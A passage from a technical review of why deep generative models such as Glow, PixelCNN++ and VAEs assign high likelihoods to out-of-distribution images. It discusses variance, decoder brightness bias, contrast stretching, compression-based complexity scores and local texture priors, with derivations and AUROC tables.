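Ignoring correlations is probably the most serious simplification. Take two neighbouring pixels that each have variance 1 in the training data, with a correlation of 0.99. Their sum varies a lot and their difference hardly at all: along those two directions the variances are 1.99 and 0.01. Now take other data in which each pixel has variance 0.5 and the two are independent. Pixel by pixel, the second set sits inside the first. Under a Gaussian fitted to the first set, however, it loses

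$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.5}{1.99} + \frac{0.5}{0.01}\right) \approx 25.1$$

nats on average, compared with 1 nat for the training data. Lower variance in every pixel is thus compatible with a far lower likelihood. The weights left in the Glow formula belong to the layers that mix a pixel's three colour values. The coupling networks, which hold whatever the flow has learned about neighbouring pixels, do not appear in it.

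Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, illustrate this objection with a ball placed in the hole of a ring. The ball has the same centre as the ring and less variance in each dimension, but the two do not overlap. They also fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. It separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 test images with an AUROC of 1.0, assigning SVHN the lower likelihood. The quadratic formula is exact for a Gaussian, so this result appears to directly refute the variance argument when correlations are included. However, the gap is strangely large, at about 204,000 nats per image, or 67 per pixel value. This could be because SVHN varies in directions in which CIFAR-10 is almost constant, or because the two datasets were prepared differently. The result needs to be replicated before it can be treated as strong evidence against the variance argument.

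Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that the quadratic amounts to treating the whole model as one Gaussian, which is a poor fit for a dataset of several distinct classes. Low-variance data with the same mean can then "contain completely different images". They trained VAEs and Glow models on only the trousers and sneakers of Fashion-MNIST, using either the usual single-peaked distribution over latent codes or one with a separate peak for each class. With two peaks, Glow's average log-likelihood for MNIST digits fell from −1,372 to −2,680, and the digits no longer scored above the clothing. Both runs used the same images, with the same variances, so variance alone cannot have determined the ranking. The same change had only a limited effect on Glow for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

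### Variance across a dataset and contrast within an image

The variances in the 2018 calculation measure how much a given pixel differs from one image to the next, while contrast is the spread of pixel values within one image. Either can be large when the other is zero, although later papers often treat them as the same bias. For example, a dataset of single-shade images, with shades spread evenly from black to white, has no contrast but a per-pixel variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, which is higher than CIFAR-10's variance of about 0.06. A thousand copies of one black-and-white checkerboard have maximum contrast but no variance across the dataset.

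The two are linked, because the total spread of all the pixel values in a dataset splits in two ways:

$$\text{variance across images} + \text{variance within the mean image} = \text{contrast} + \text{variance of brightness}.$$

The first term is the per-pixel variance averaged over positions, contrast is the average variance within an image, and the last term measures how much average brightness varies between images. If the mean image is nearly featureless, the variance across images is roughly the sum of contrast and the variation in brightness. SVHN's lower variances could therefore come from lower contrast, less variation in brightness between images, or both. Graying the images can't distinguish these explanations, because it shrinks all four terms by the same factor.

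Low contrast does not guarantee a high likelihood. In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) used a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 to score images of one uniform colour. These images have no contrast, but their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to 0 depending on the colour.

### Why a perfect copy scores differently by brightness

The VAE work is more exact about where a bias enters. A VAE's decoder outputs a distribution over possible values for each pixel, and the reconstruction part of the score is the log-probability, or log-density, of the pixel's actual value under this distribution. The model's designer chooses the family of distributions.

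Chauhan, U and colleagues (2021), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, scored artificial images of a single grey level and found a U-shaped curve: black and white images got the highest likelihoods and mid-grey the lowest. Their decoder used the continuous Bernoulli distribution, which Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019), in *The continuous Bernoulli*, had introduced to repair a common error. Many VAEs applied the ordinary Bernoulli distribution, whose only outcomes are 0 and 1, to pixel values anywhere in between, and so left out a normalising constant. With the constant restored, the density is

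$$p(x \mid \lambda) = C(\lambda)\,\lambda^{x}(1-\lambda)^{1-x}, \qquad C(\lambda) = \frac{2\tanh^{-1}(1-2\lambda)}{1-2\lambda},$$

with $C(\tfrac12) = 2$. The decoder supplies one number per pixel, $\lambda$ (between 0 and 1), and the rebuilt pixel value is the mean of the distribution. The $\lambda$ that gives an observed value $x$ its highest density is the one whose mean equals $x$, so a perfect copy also earns the best score available. Call that parameter $\lambda^*$.

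For a mid-grey pixel, $x = 0.5$ and $\lambda^* = 0.5$, so the density is $2 \times 0.5^{0.5} \times 0.5^{0.5} = 1$ and its logarithm is 0 nats.

For a darker pixel, $x = 0.144$, the best $\lambda$ is very close to 0.001. This gives $C \approx 6.92$, $\lambda^x \approx 0.370$ and $(1-\lambda)^{1-x} \approx 0.999$, so the density is 2.56 and its logarithm is 0.94 nats. Over 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST image, a perfectly reconstructed dark image scores about 737 nats more than a perfectly reconstructed mid-grey one.

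The cause is the shape of the distribution. Because it has only one parameter, its density can be skewed towards black or white but cannot form a narrow peak in the middle. When its mean is 0.5, the density is completely flat. A decoder that reconstructs a mid-grey pixel exactly therefore receives the same likelihood as one that assigns equal probability to every shade.

Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, compared this ceiling across decoders. The values below follow from the formulas, in nats per pixel.

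| Decoder distribution | Mid-grey (0.5) | Dark (0.144) | One level above black (1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | −0.69 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Continuous Bernoulli | 0 | 0.94 | 4.54 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

Restoring the normalising constant made the density proper but also strengthened the brightness bias. A Gaussian of fixed width can be centred on any pixel value, so its maximum density is the same for all of them.

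Black backgrounds can therefore raise the score in a second way. An autoregressive model scores a black pixel highly because its neighbours make it easy to predict. A black pixel would also score well in a continuous Bernoulli VAE, even if it were no easier to predict than a grey one.

### Subtracting the ceiling

The VAE's likelihood is an average over codes $z$ drawn from the encoder $q(z \mid x)$:

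$$\log p(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right].$$

Chauhan and colleagues divide the reconstruction term $p(x \mid z)$ by its value for a perfect copy, $p_{cB}(x; \lambda^*)$. That value depends on the image and not on the code, so it comes out of the average:

$$\log p^{c}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{cB}(x; \lambda^*).$$

The corrected score needs no retraining or second network. A numerical search finds $\lambda^*$ for each pixel value, except for the ordinary Bernoulli, where $\lambda^* = x$. On the artificial uniform images, the correction removed the U-shape from the reconstruction term.

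The correction equalises only the highest score that pixels of different brightness can reach. Brightness still affects how much the score drops for a given error, and the decoder gets every pixel in a real image at least slightly wrong. For example, if a pixel's true value is 0.5 and the decoder outputs 0.45, the corrected score drops by about 0.015 nats. If the true value is 0.144 and the decoder outputs 0.194, the error is still 0.05, but the score drops by about 0.044 nats, almost three times as much.

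### The empirical version for categorical decoders

A categorical decoder assigns a separate probability to each of the 256 pixel values. It could put all its probability on the right value at any brightness, so there is no brightness-dependent maximum likelihood to subtract. But Chauhan and colleagues found the same U-shape in a categorical VAE trained on CelebA. They attribute it to edge effects. The decoder spreads its probability around its best guess. Around mid-grey it can spread in both directions, but near black or white it has room on only one side, so the probability is concentrated in a narrower peak.

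They estimate this bias from the training images. The VAE reconstructs each image, and they record the probability that the decoder assigns to each pixel's true value. For each of the 256 levels in each colour channel, they average these probabilities within each image and then across images, and store the logarithm of the result in a table. The correction for a test image is the average, over its pixels, of the table entries for their values.

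This table may contain more than edge effects. Black pixels in Fashion-MNIST mostly sit in large black areas, so the decoder would predict them easily even if the shade itself gave no advantage. Subtracting the average score for black therefore also removes part of the background effect. The correction resembles the likelihood ratio, with a background model that scores each pixel by its shade without using its neighbours.

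### The direction of the contrast effect

Contrast has opposite effects on likelihood under the two decoders. With the continuous Bernoulli, higher-contrast images get higher likelihoods, and the top-scoring CelebA images are faces that stand out sharply against dark backgrounds. This happens because raising contrast moves pixels away from mid-grey, where the ceiling on the score is lowest. With the categorical decoder, high-contrast images get lower likelihoods, which Chauhan and colleagues attribute to the VAE reconstructing them less accurately.

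The categorical result agrees with the graying experiment on Glow. The continuous Bernoulli result contradicts it, because graying an image should lower its score under that distribution. Whether low-contrast images look more probable therefore depends partly on the model builder's choice of output distribution.

Yong and colleagues provide further evidence for this by training autoencoders with the same network design on the same images and changing only the decoder distribution. The table gives the AUROC of their VAEs with the average reconstruction log-likelihood as the score.

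| Trained on | OOD images | Bernoulli | Continuous Bernoulli | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.393 | 0.301 | 0.987 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.045 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.455 | 0.435 | 0.973 |

Switching to a Gaussian likelihood removed the reversal on digits but produced one on house numbers. With the variance fixed at 1, the Gaussian score depends only on squared error, and smooth, low-contrast images are probably easy to reconstruct with a small squared error. Yong and colleagues suggest that their CIFAR-10 models had merely learned to copy any input, since the reconstructed house numbers closely resembled the originals.

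They also attribute the Fashion-MNIST reversal in earlier papers to the Bernoulli decoder. This cannot be right in general, because the reversal also appeared in PixelCNN++ and Glow, which have no such decoder, and in the VAEs of Nalisnick and colleagues, which had categorical outputs. The Bernoulli ceiling is still sufficient to produce a reversal on dark images.

### Contrast stretching

The remedy Chauhan and colleagues chose for contrast is a standard preprocessing step. For each image, let $a$ be the 5th percentile of its pixel values and $r$ the distance from the 5th to the 95th. Every pixel then becomes

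$$x_i' = \min\!\left(\max\!\left(0, \frac{x_i - a}{r}\right), 1\right).$$

If an image's 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.3 and 0.7, contrast stretching moves a pixel at 0.35 to 0.125, leaves one at 0.5 unchanged, and turns one at 0.8 pure white. The stretching applies to both the training and the test images and comes before the brightness correction.

Graying an image or brightening it uniformly moves the percentiles with the pixels, so the stretched result is the same apart from rounding and clipping. The change that raised Glow's likelihood therefore cannot affect a VAE that receives only stretched images. Stretching removes differences in both overall brightness and contrast, so its success does not show which of them caused the detection failures.

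### Results on nine datasets

Chauhan and colleagues tested the two steps together on 41 pairs of training and test data, rather than the usual two. The four grey datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters (EMNIST) and hand signs. The five colour datasets were SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, traffic-camera photographs of cars (CompCars) and German road signs (GTSRB). The researchers trained a VAE on each dataset six times and tested it on random noise and on the other datasets of the same type, grey or colour.

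With the continuous Bernoulli decoder, the corrected score separated Fashion-MNIST from MNIST perfectly. For the CelebA model, AUROCs rose from between 0.47 and 0.79 to between 0.85 and 0.88, excluding the noise test. Nearly every other pair also improved, as did nearly every pair with the categorical decoder. The CIFAR-10 model still performed poorly, with AUROCs of 0.37 to 0.66 excluding the noise test, so the correction did not solve the best-known case of the reversal.

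Stretching was essential for the colour datasets, and it helped even when applied only to the test images, with a VAE trained on unstretched ones. Equalising the histogram of pixel values worked about as well. Training on images with randomly varied brightness and contrast did not help, and sometimes made detection slightly worse.

They also tried whitening, which equalises the variance of the colour channels and removes the correlation between them. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, whitening followed by the brightness correction scored 0.85 against SVHN, far better than stretching. But with SVHN as the training set, the same procedure scored 0.39 against CIFAR-10 and 0.05 against the car photographs, so the reversal now occurred in the other direction. Chauhan and colleagues warn that a high score on one difficult pair may reflect this kind of over-correction.

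They attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to the variety of its images. VAEs trained on only its aeroplanes, ships, frogs or deer scored 6 to 20 AUROC points higher on average (on a scale of 100), though still lower than the models for cars and road signs. They also argue that a VAE has to rebuild each feature in its exact place, so its likelihood depends on position as well as on what the image shows. Shifting road signs by up to ten pixels, turning faces upside down or rotating cars by 90 degrees lowered the corrected likelihood under a VAE trained on that same kind of image. The correction removed much of the effect of brightness and contrast, but familiar objects in unfamiliar positions still looked like outliers.

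The method is also specific to VAEs. Umapathi and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Chauhan's, write that it does not readily extend to PixelCNN++. For that model they used the relations between nearby and distant pixels, and they applied the brightness correction and contrast stretching only to their VAEs.

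## Image complexity as the cause, and compression as the yardstick

The corrections for brightness and contrast apply to VAEs. Serrà and colleagues looked for a property that would explain the likelihoods of both autoregressive models and flows, and settled on image complexity. They argue that the likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is, regardless of what it shows.

### Twelve datasets in order of likelihood

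Most earlier work compared two or three datasets at a time. Serrà and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored images from twelve datasets, all at 32×32 pixels with three colour channels. Two were synthetic. Each image in Constant is a single random colour, and each image in Noise consists of independent random values.

Glow gave the highest likelihoods to Constant, followed by Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It gave the lowest to Noise, with German road signs and TinyImageNet (shrunken ImageNet photographs) just above it. In the published averages for PixelCNN++, the datasets between these two groups are, in descending order, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), CelebA and FaceScrub (another collection of faces). CIFAR-10, the training data, ranks only sixth of the twelve. Simpler datasets rank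 above it and busier ones below, which would explain why the reversal affects some test sets and not others.

The list also helps to separate complexity from other explanations. Constant comes first, although the variance argument for flows would put it below CIFAR-10 because its random colours vary more from image to image. Low contrast does not fully explain the ranking either, because MNIST's light strokes on black have strong contrast and still score far above the photographs. The background account fits better, since the four top datasets are all largely empty space, but it gives no obvious way to rank one set of photographs against another.

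### Noise averaged over larger and larger blocks

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so Serrà and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took random noise images, replaced each block of pixels with its average colour, and scored the results with the models trained on CIFAR-10. The blocks were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, so the images ranged from pure noise to one flat colour. The log-likelihood rose with each increase in block width. They infer that complexity plays a major role in the likelihood, because only the block size changed.

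That inference is premature, because averaging also reduces the spread of pixel values. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 74 grey levels. Averaging over 2×2 blocks halves this to 37, and averaging over the full 32×32 image reduces it to about 2.3, so the flat images are all close to mid-grey. Contrast and variance across images therefore fall along with complexity, and the variance argument predicts the same rising curve. Stretching each averaged image back to its original contrast would have separated the two explanations.

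### Compressed length as a measure of complexity

The standard theoretical measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. No algorithm can compute it, but any lossless compressor gives an upper bound. Serrà and colleagues therefore define the complexity of an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values as

$$L(x) = \frac{\text{length of the compressed file in bits}}{d}.$$

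An image's compressed length in bits, divided by its number of dimensions, has the same unit as the usual likelihood score, bits per dimension. The compressors were PNG, JPEG2000 and the more recent FLIF, and the lengths exclude file headers. The table gives the correlation between compressed length and log-likelihood over all the datasets together.

| Model | Trained on | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
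|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | −0.94 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Glow | Fashion-MNIST | −0.77 | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| PixelCNN++ | Fashion-MNIST | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.78 |

A straight-line fit on compressed length accounts for 81% to 92% of the variance in log-likelihood for the CIFAR-10 models and 56% to 61% for the Fashion-MNIST models. Pooling the datasets probably inflates these figures, because Constant and Noise lie at opposite extremes of both quantities and would make almost any relationship look linear.

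Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, avoided that problem by testing within one dataset. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density and compared the ranking with one by JPEG file size, smallest first. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.73 for iGPT, an autoregressive transformer. So the link with complexity holds among images from the same dataset, although JPEG compression discards some fine detail.

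Lu and colleagues also retrained models on the least probable 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which are the most complex. Glow ranked the test images almost exactly as before, with a correlation of 1.00. When they trained on a single complex image, the ranking still correlated with the original at 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow and 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT. An abundance of simple training images therefore can't explain why simple test images score highly. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports a strong correlation between likelihood and PNG size in a diffusion model too, and treats file size as a proxy for intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary locally.

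Umapathi and colleagues found a wide range of scores among single-colour images, so complexity alone does not explain the scores. Serrà and colleagues' claim that simple images "always" yield the highest likelihoods is too strong.

### The score S

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting it:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A high $S$ marks an image as OOD. The first term is the number of bits per value that the trained model needs to encode the image, and the second is the number that the general-purpose compressor needs. $S$ is therefore lowest for images on which the trained model saves the most bits per value compared with the compressor.

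The subtraction amounts to a likelihood ratio because a compressor implies a probability distribution. A decoder has to tell every file apart, so only a few images can have very short files. If an image with a file of $k$ bits gets probability $2^{-k}$, the probabilities of all possible images add up to at most 1. The compressor's probability for $x$ is then $p_0(x) = 2^{-dL(x)}$, so $L(x) = -\tfrac{1}{d}\log_2 p_0(x)$, and substituting this into the definition gives

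$$S(x) = \frac{1}{d}\log_2\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}.$$

This is the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues with a different sign and scale, and with an ordinary compressor in place of their noise-trained background model. It needs no second network, noise rate or weight penalty.

Two invented images show how the correction works. Both scores come from a model trained on CIFAR-10.

| | Photograph like the training data | Smooth house number |
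|---|---|---|
| Trained model, bits per dimension | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Compressor, bits per dimension | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| $S$ | −2.5 | −1.8 |

Likelihood alone ranks the house number as more familiar than the photograph, because the trained model needs 1.1 fewer bits per value to encode it. But the house number also compresses well, and the model uses only 1.8 fewer bits than the compressor on it, compared with 2.5 fewer on the photograph. The house number therefore has the higher $S$, which ranks the two images correctly.

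Serrà and colleagues suggest several ways to use the score, including a fixed threshold at zero, but their experiments use $S$ only to rank images. With equal prior odds for the two models, a positive $S$ means that the compressor is the more probable source of the image. In the example, a threshold at zero would flag neither image. A modern generative model can easily encode even unfamiliar images in fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor, so $S$ may rank images correctly even when zero is a useless threshold.

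### The original results

The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor for $S$. The last column uses compressed length alone as the score, with longer files treated as more unusual.

| Images scored | Glow, likelihood | Glow, $S$ | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, $S$ | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
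| Omniglot | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.013 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 | 0.483 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 | 0.414 |
| FaceScrub | 0.646 | 0.859 | 0.643 | 0.760 | 0.452 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 | 0.548 |
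| Road signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 | 0.356 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 | not given |

$S$ corrects every reversal in the table. It is weak on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with PixelCNN++ on TinyImageNet it does worse than the plain likelihood. Serrà and colleagues note that these two datasets share some classes with CIFAR-10, so some of their images show familiar kinds of objects and are not OOD in that sense.

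The gains on the simplest datasets are less impressive because a cruder rule also does well there without a compressor. That rule flags any image whose log-likelihood is far from the training average in either direction, and with Glow it scored at least 0.963 on the top four rows and 0.845 on SVHN. The CelebA faces are a better test, because the cruder rule scored only 0.458 on them and $S$ scored 0.863.

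The last column shows where that gain comes from. Serrà and colleagues write that compressed length could replace the likelihood with almost the same result. This is true for SVHN and the simpler datasets, but not for the road signs, which tend to compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs and still get lower likelihoods. The trained model must have learned something about CIFAR-10 that makes road signs improbable, and the subtraction makes its effect visible.

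### The choice of compressor

Serrà and colleagues describe $S$ as parameter-free. They report no large difference between compressors except in a few isolated cases, which include the two best-known tests in the field.

| Trained on | OOD images | Model | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Glow | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | PixelCNN++ | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.967 |
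| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Glow | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Glow | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

JPEG2000 is the best compressor for house numbers but no better than guessing for digits with Glow. The compressor is effectively a setting, and someone without examples of OOD images would have no good way to choose it. Serrà and colleagues expect stronger compressors to give better detection, but FLIF, which almost always produced the smallest files, does not give the best detection in every row.

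They also report that larger Glow models do better. The AUROC on SVHN rises from 0.783 to 0.950 when each block has 32 flow steps instead of 16. That comparison is labelled PNG, but the figures for the largest model are identical to those listed elsewhere for FLIF. With PNG, the same model scores 0.787. If the smaller models did use PNG, most of the apparent benefit of size on SVHN comes from the change of compressor.

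### The training-set objection

Schirrmeister and colleagues object that the original AUROCs compare OOD test images with images the model had trained on. A generative model usually assigns somewhat higher likelihood to its training images than to new images of the same kind, so memorisation could raise a detector's AUROC. Standard practice is to use held-out images for both the in-distribution and OOD sets.

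Serrà and colleagues confirmed this to them in writing, but could not supply the training code or models for a corrected calculation at the time. The paper itself states that the in-distribution scores come from the training partition, so the dispute is about whether the scores are comparable, not whether their source was disclosed.

The last row of the main results table gives a rough idea of how much memorisation inflates the scores. It treats unseen CIFAR-10 images as OOD, so a score above 0.5 reflects the difference between seen and unseen images. For PixelCNN++, $S$ scores 0.514 on this row, so memorisation can hardly explain its 0.929 on SVHN. For Glow, $S$ scores 0.618, which makes its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 look much weaker. When Schirrmeister and colleagues rebuilt the method with PNG and held-out images, Glow scored 0.754 on SVHN, not far below the original PNG figure of 0.787.

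### Why simple images might score highly in a flow

A correlation with file size does not explain how simplicity raises the likelihood. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) argue that simplicity raises the likelihood in flows because simple images land in dense regions of the latent space, the space of codes $z = f(x)$. For a standard Gaussian, the densest region is around the origin.

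Their argument considers a small patch of codes around $z$. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which the flow stretches distances between the corresponding images. If two codes are at least $\epsilon$ apart, their images must be at least $\epsilon/K$ apart. Let $P$ be the share of codes in the patch that lie within $\epsilon$ of $z$. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives

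$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{K^2}(1-P) \le \text{average squared difference between the images}.$$

The next step is experimental. Osada and colleagues took block-averaged noise images at six levels of complexity, sampled 1,024 codes near the code of each, and turned these back into images. The average squared difference from the original grew roughly in proportion to $e^{L(x)}$, with complexity measured by JPEG2000. Putting the two steps together gives

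$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{K^2}(1-P) \le c\,e^{L(x)},$$

where $c$ is a constant. For a simple image the right-hand side is small, so either $P$ or $K$ has to be large. They take a large $P$ to mean that the code lies in a dense region, which raises the code term of the log-likelihood. A large $K$ leaves room for a large stretching term.

The inequality alone does not establish this. $P$ measures how tightly codes cluster within the patch, not how dense the patch is compared with the rest of the latent space, and a large $K$ could satisfy the inequality without any change in $P$. The argument therefore depends mainly on how actual flows behave.

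Osada and colleagues tested five flows: Glow, constant-volume Glow, two residual flows (iResNet and ResFlow) and a flow with whole-number codes. They used the block-averaged noise and 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images, which they made more complex by adding small patches of faint noise or simpler by averaging blocks of pixels. In all ten combinations of flow and image set, simpler images had codes closer to the origin. In the three flows whose stretching term can vary, that term also rose as complexity fell. This helps to explain why Nalisnick and colleagues could not remove the reversal by fixing the stretching term, since the code term then has to account for the whole effect.

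SVHN fits this explanation less well. In a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from the origin, as do CIFAR-10 codes. SVHN codes lie at almost the same distance, so they are no closer to the dense centre. Osada and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity would have moved the SVHN codes much further out, and that the images' simplicity happened to bring them back to the same radius. This is possible, but it is hard to confirm two opposing effects from the final position alone. The code term did not favour SVHN in the original Glow experiment either. Dense regions of the latent space therefore explain at most half of what happens with SVHN, the most famous case.

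### Complexity as a second variable

Subtraction corrects accurately for complexity only if each extra bit in the compressed file corresponds to exactly one extra bit under the trained model. In the invented example, the photograph took 1.8 more bits than the house number to compress but only 1.1 more under the model. Subtracting the full compressed size therefore makes complex images look too familiar, which is a problem when the unfamiliar images are the complex ones.

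Suppose that a model trained on SVHN encodes a house number in 2.1 bits and a photograph in 3.7 bits, while a compressor needs 4.2 bits for the house number and 6.0 for the photograph. The photograph has the lower likelihood, which correctly marks it as unusual. But $S$ is −2.1 for the house number and −2.3 for the photograph, so the photograph looks more familiar under $S$. When Osada and colleagues ran $S$ with Glow and JPEG2000, this swapped pair scored 0.081.

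Other work suggests that the right rate depends on the compressor. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, study how to tell whether an image was in a model's training set. Their test statistic is an error that also grows with image complexity, so they divide it by complexity raised to a power. When they measured complexity by JPEG length, the fitted power was 1 on all three of their datasets, but other compressors would have needed a separate calibration. The division improved the AUROC of their test by up to 15%. Lu and colleagues applied a JPEG-based correction to Glow and found that it under-corrected, since the corrected ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with simplicity. However, JPEG discards fine detail, so this was not a test of $S$ as originally defined.

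Osada and colleagues avoid choosing a rate. They describe each training image by two numbers, its complexity and the log-density of its code, and fit a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of three bell-shaped clusters, to these points. A test image with low density under the mixture counts as OOD. *Likelihood-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection with Invertible Generative Models* (Ahmadian and Lindsten, 2021) had already combined image complexity with statistics from a flow's encoder.

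The next table gives the AUROCs of the two-variable detector with CIFAR-10 as the training set. Osada and colleagues fitted each mixture to 1,024 training images and tested it on held-out images, so the training-set objection does not apply.

| OOD images | Glow | ResFlow | iResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.915 | 0.935 | 0.875 |
| CelebA | 0.832 | 0.999 | 0.623 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.886 | 0.935 | 0.620 |
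| LSUN bedrooms | 0.870 | 0.940 | 0.814 |
| LSUN living rooms | 0.893 | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| LSUN towers | 0.884 | 0.919 | 0.805 |
| Noise averaged over 4×4 blocks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.108 |

Subtraction scored slightly higher on SVHN, at 0.941, but at most 0.614 on the other five sets of photographs. The two-variable detector performs more consistently across datasets, but it is not reliable with every flow. With iResNet it fails badly on one kind of noise, and with ResFlow trained on SVHN it scored below 0.60 on images of towers. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the Glow version reached 0.986. A test on full-sized ImageNet photographs gave AUROCs of at least 0.981, but the only OOD images were block-averaged noise.

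Osada and colleagues also applied the method to PixelCNN++, with the full log-likelihood as the second number, and report large improvements, but their baseline probably has a reversed sign. For the plain likelihood, they list an AUROC of 0.834 on SVHN with a model trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.019 on CIFAR-10 with a model trained on SVHN. Serrà and colleagues had measured 0.083 for the first pair, and Schirrmeister and colleagues 0.979 for the second. With the sign corrected, adding complexity to the model trained on CIFAR-10 raises the AUROC on SVHN from 0.166 to 0.953 but lowers it on CelebA from 0.856 to 0.757. It also lowers the AUROC for the model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, from 0.981 to 0.915.

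The two-variable detector treats unusual complexity as evidence that an image is out of distribution, whereas $S$ tries to remove the influence of complexity. Osada and colleagues observe that the code density alone cannot separate SVHN from CIFAR-10, while complexity alone cannot separate CelebA from CIFAR-10. House numbers therefore stand out largely because they are smoother than the training photographs. That is enough to tell one dataset from another, but the detector could also flag a smooth photograph of a familiar animal, and it might miss an unfamiliar animal in a photograph as busy as the training ones. Osada and colleagues tested only differences between whole datasets and left the detection of unfamiliar objects to future work.

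## Local texture and frequency: whether fine detail is the nuisance or the signal

Simple images score highly even under models trained only on busy photographs. Work from 2020 examined the models to explain this and found that they mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in any photograph. On this account, fine detail determines the score and obscures what the image shows. Cai and Li (2022) concluded almost the opposite. They treat the smooth parts of an image as the nuisance and add fine detail to the model's input because it contains the outlines of objects.

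### What all photographs have in common

In nearly every photograph, a pixel has about the same value as the pixels around it. Schirrmeister and colleagues argue that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, learns such local relations from whatever photographs it trains on, and that these relations account for most of the likelihood. They call this knowledge the domain prior because it applies to natural images in general. Smooth images fit this prior better than busy ones, so SVHN should get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 whichever of the two a model has trained on.

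A very crude substitute for Glow, using one number per pixel, can reproduce most of Glow's ranking of images by likelihood. The number is the difference between the pixel's value and the mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood. The 100-bin histograms of these differences for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and 80 Million Tiny Images (a huge and varied collection of small photographs) all centre on zero and overlap heavily, with the tallest peak for SVHN. An image's score is the sum of the log-densities of its pixels' differences. This score is not a true likelihood, but its rank correlation with Glow's likelihood was above 0.83, whether Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or Tiny Images.

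A small Glow that processes only 8×8 patches matched the full Glow's ranking of images even more closely, with a correlation above 0.95. It cuts an image into 16 patches, scores each separately and adds up the scores, so it has no information about how the patches fit together. Full Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images also ranked images similarly, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the correlation was 0.85.

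The training set has little effect on the scores. On CIFAR-10 test images, a Glow trained on Tiny Images scored 3.41 bits per dimension, and one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 scored 3.40. Removing the CIFAR-10 images from Tiny Images made no substantial difference.

A rough calculation shows why the object has so little effect on the likelihood. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that, with ten equally common classes, the label of a CIFAR-10 image carries at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. That is about 3.3 bits, while encoding the whole image with Glow takes about 10,400 bits. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because an object's shape carries more information than its label. But the average gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the original 2018 test was about 3,300 bits, a thousand times the label's maximum.

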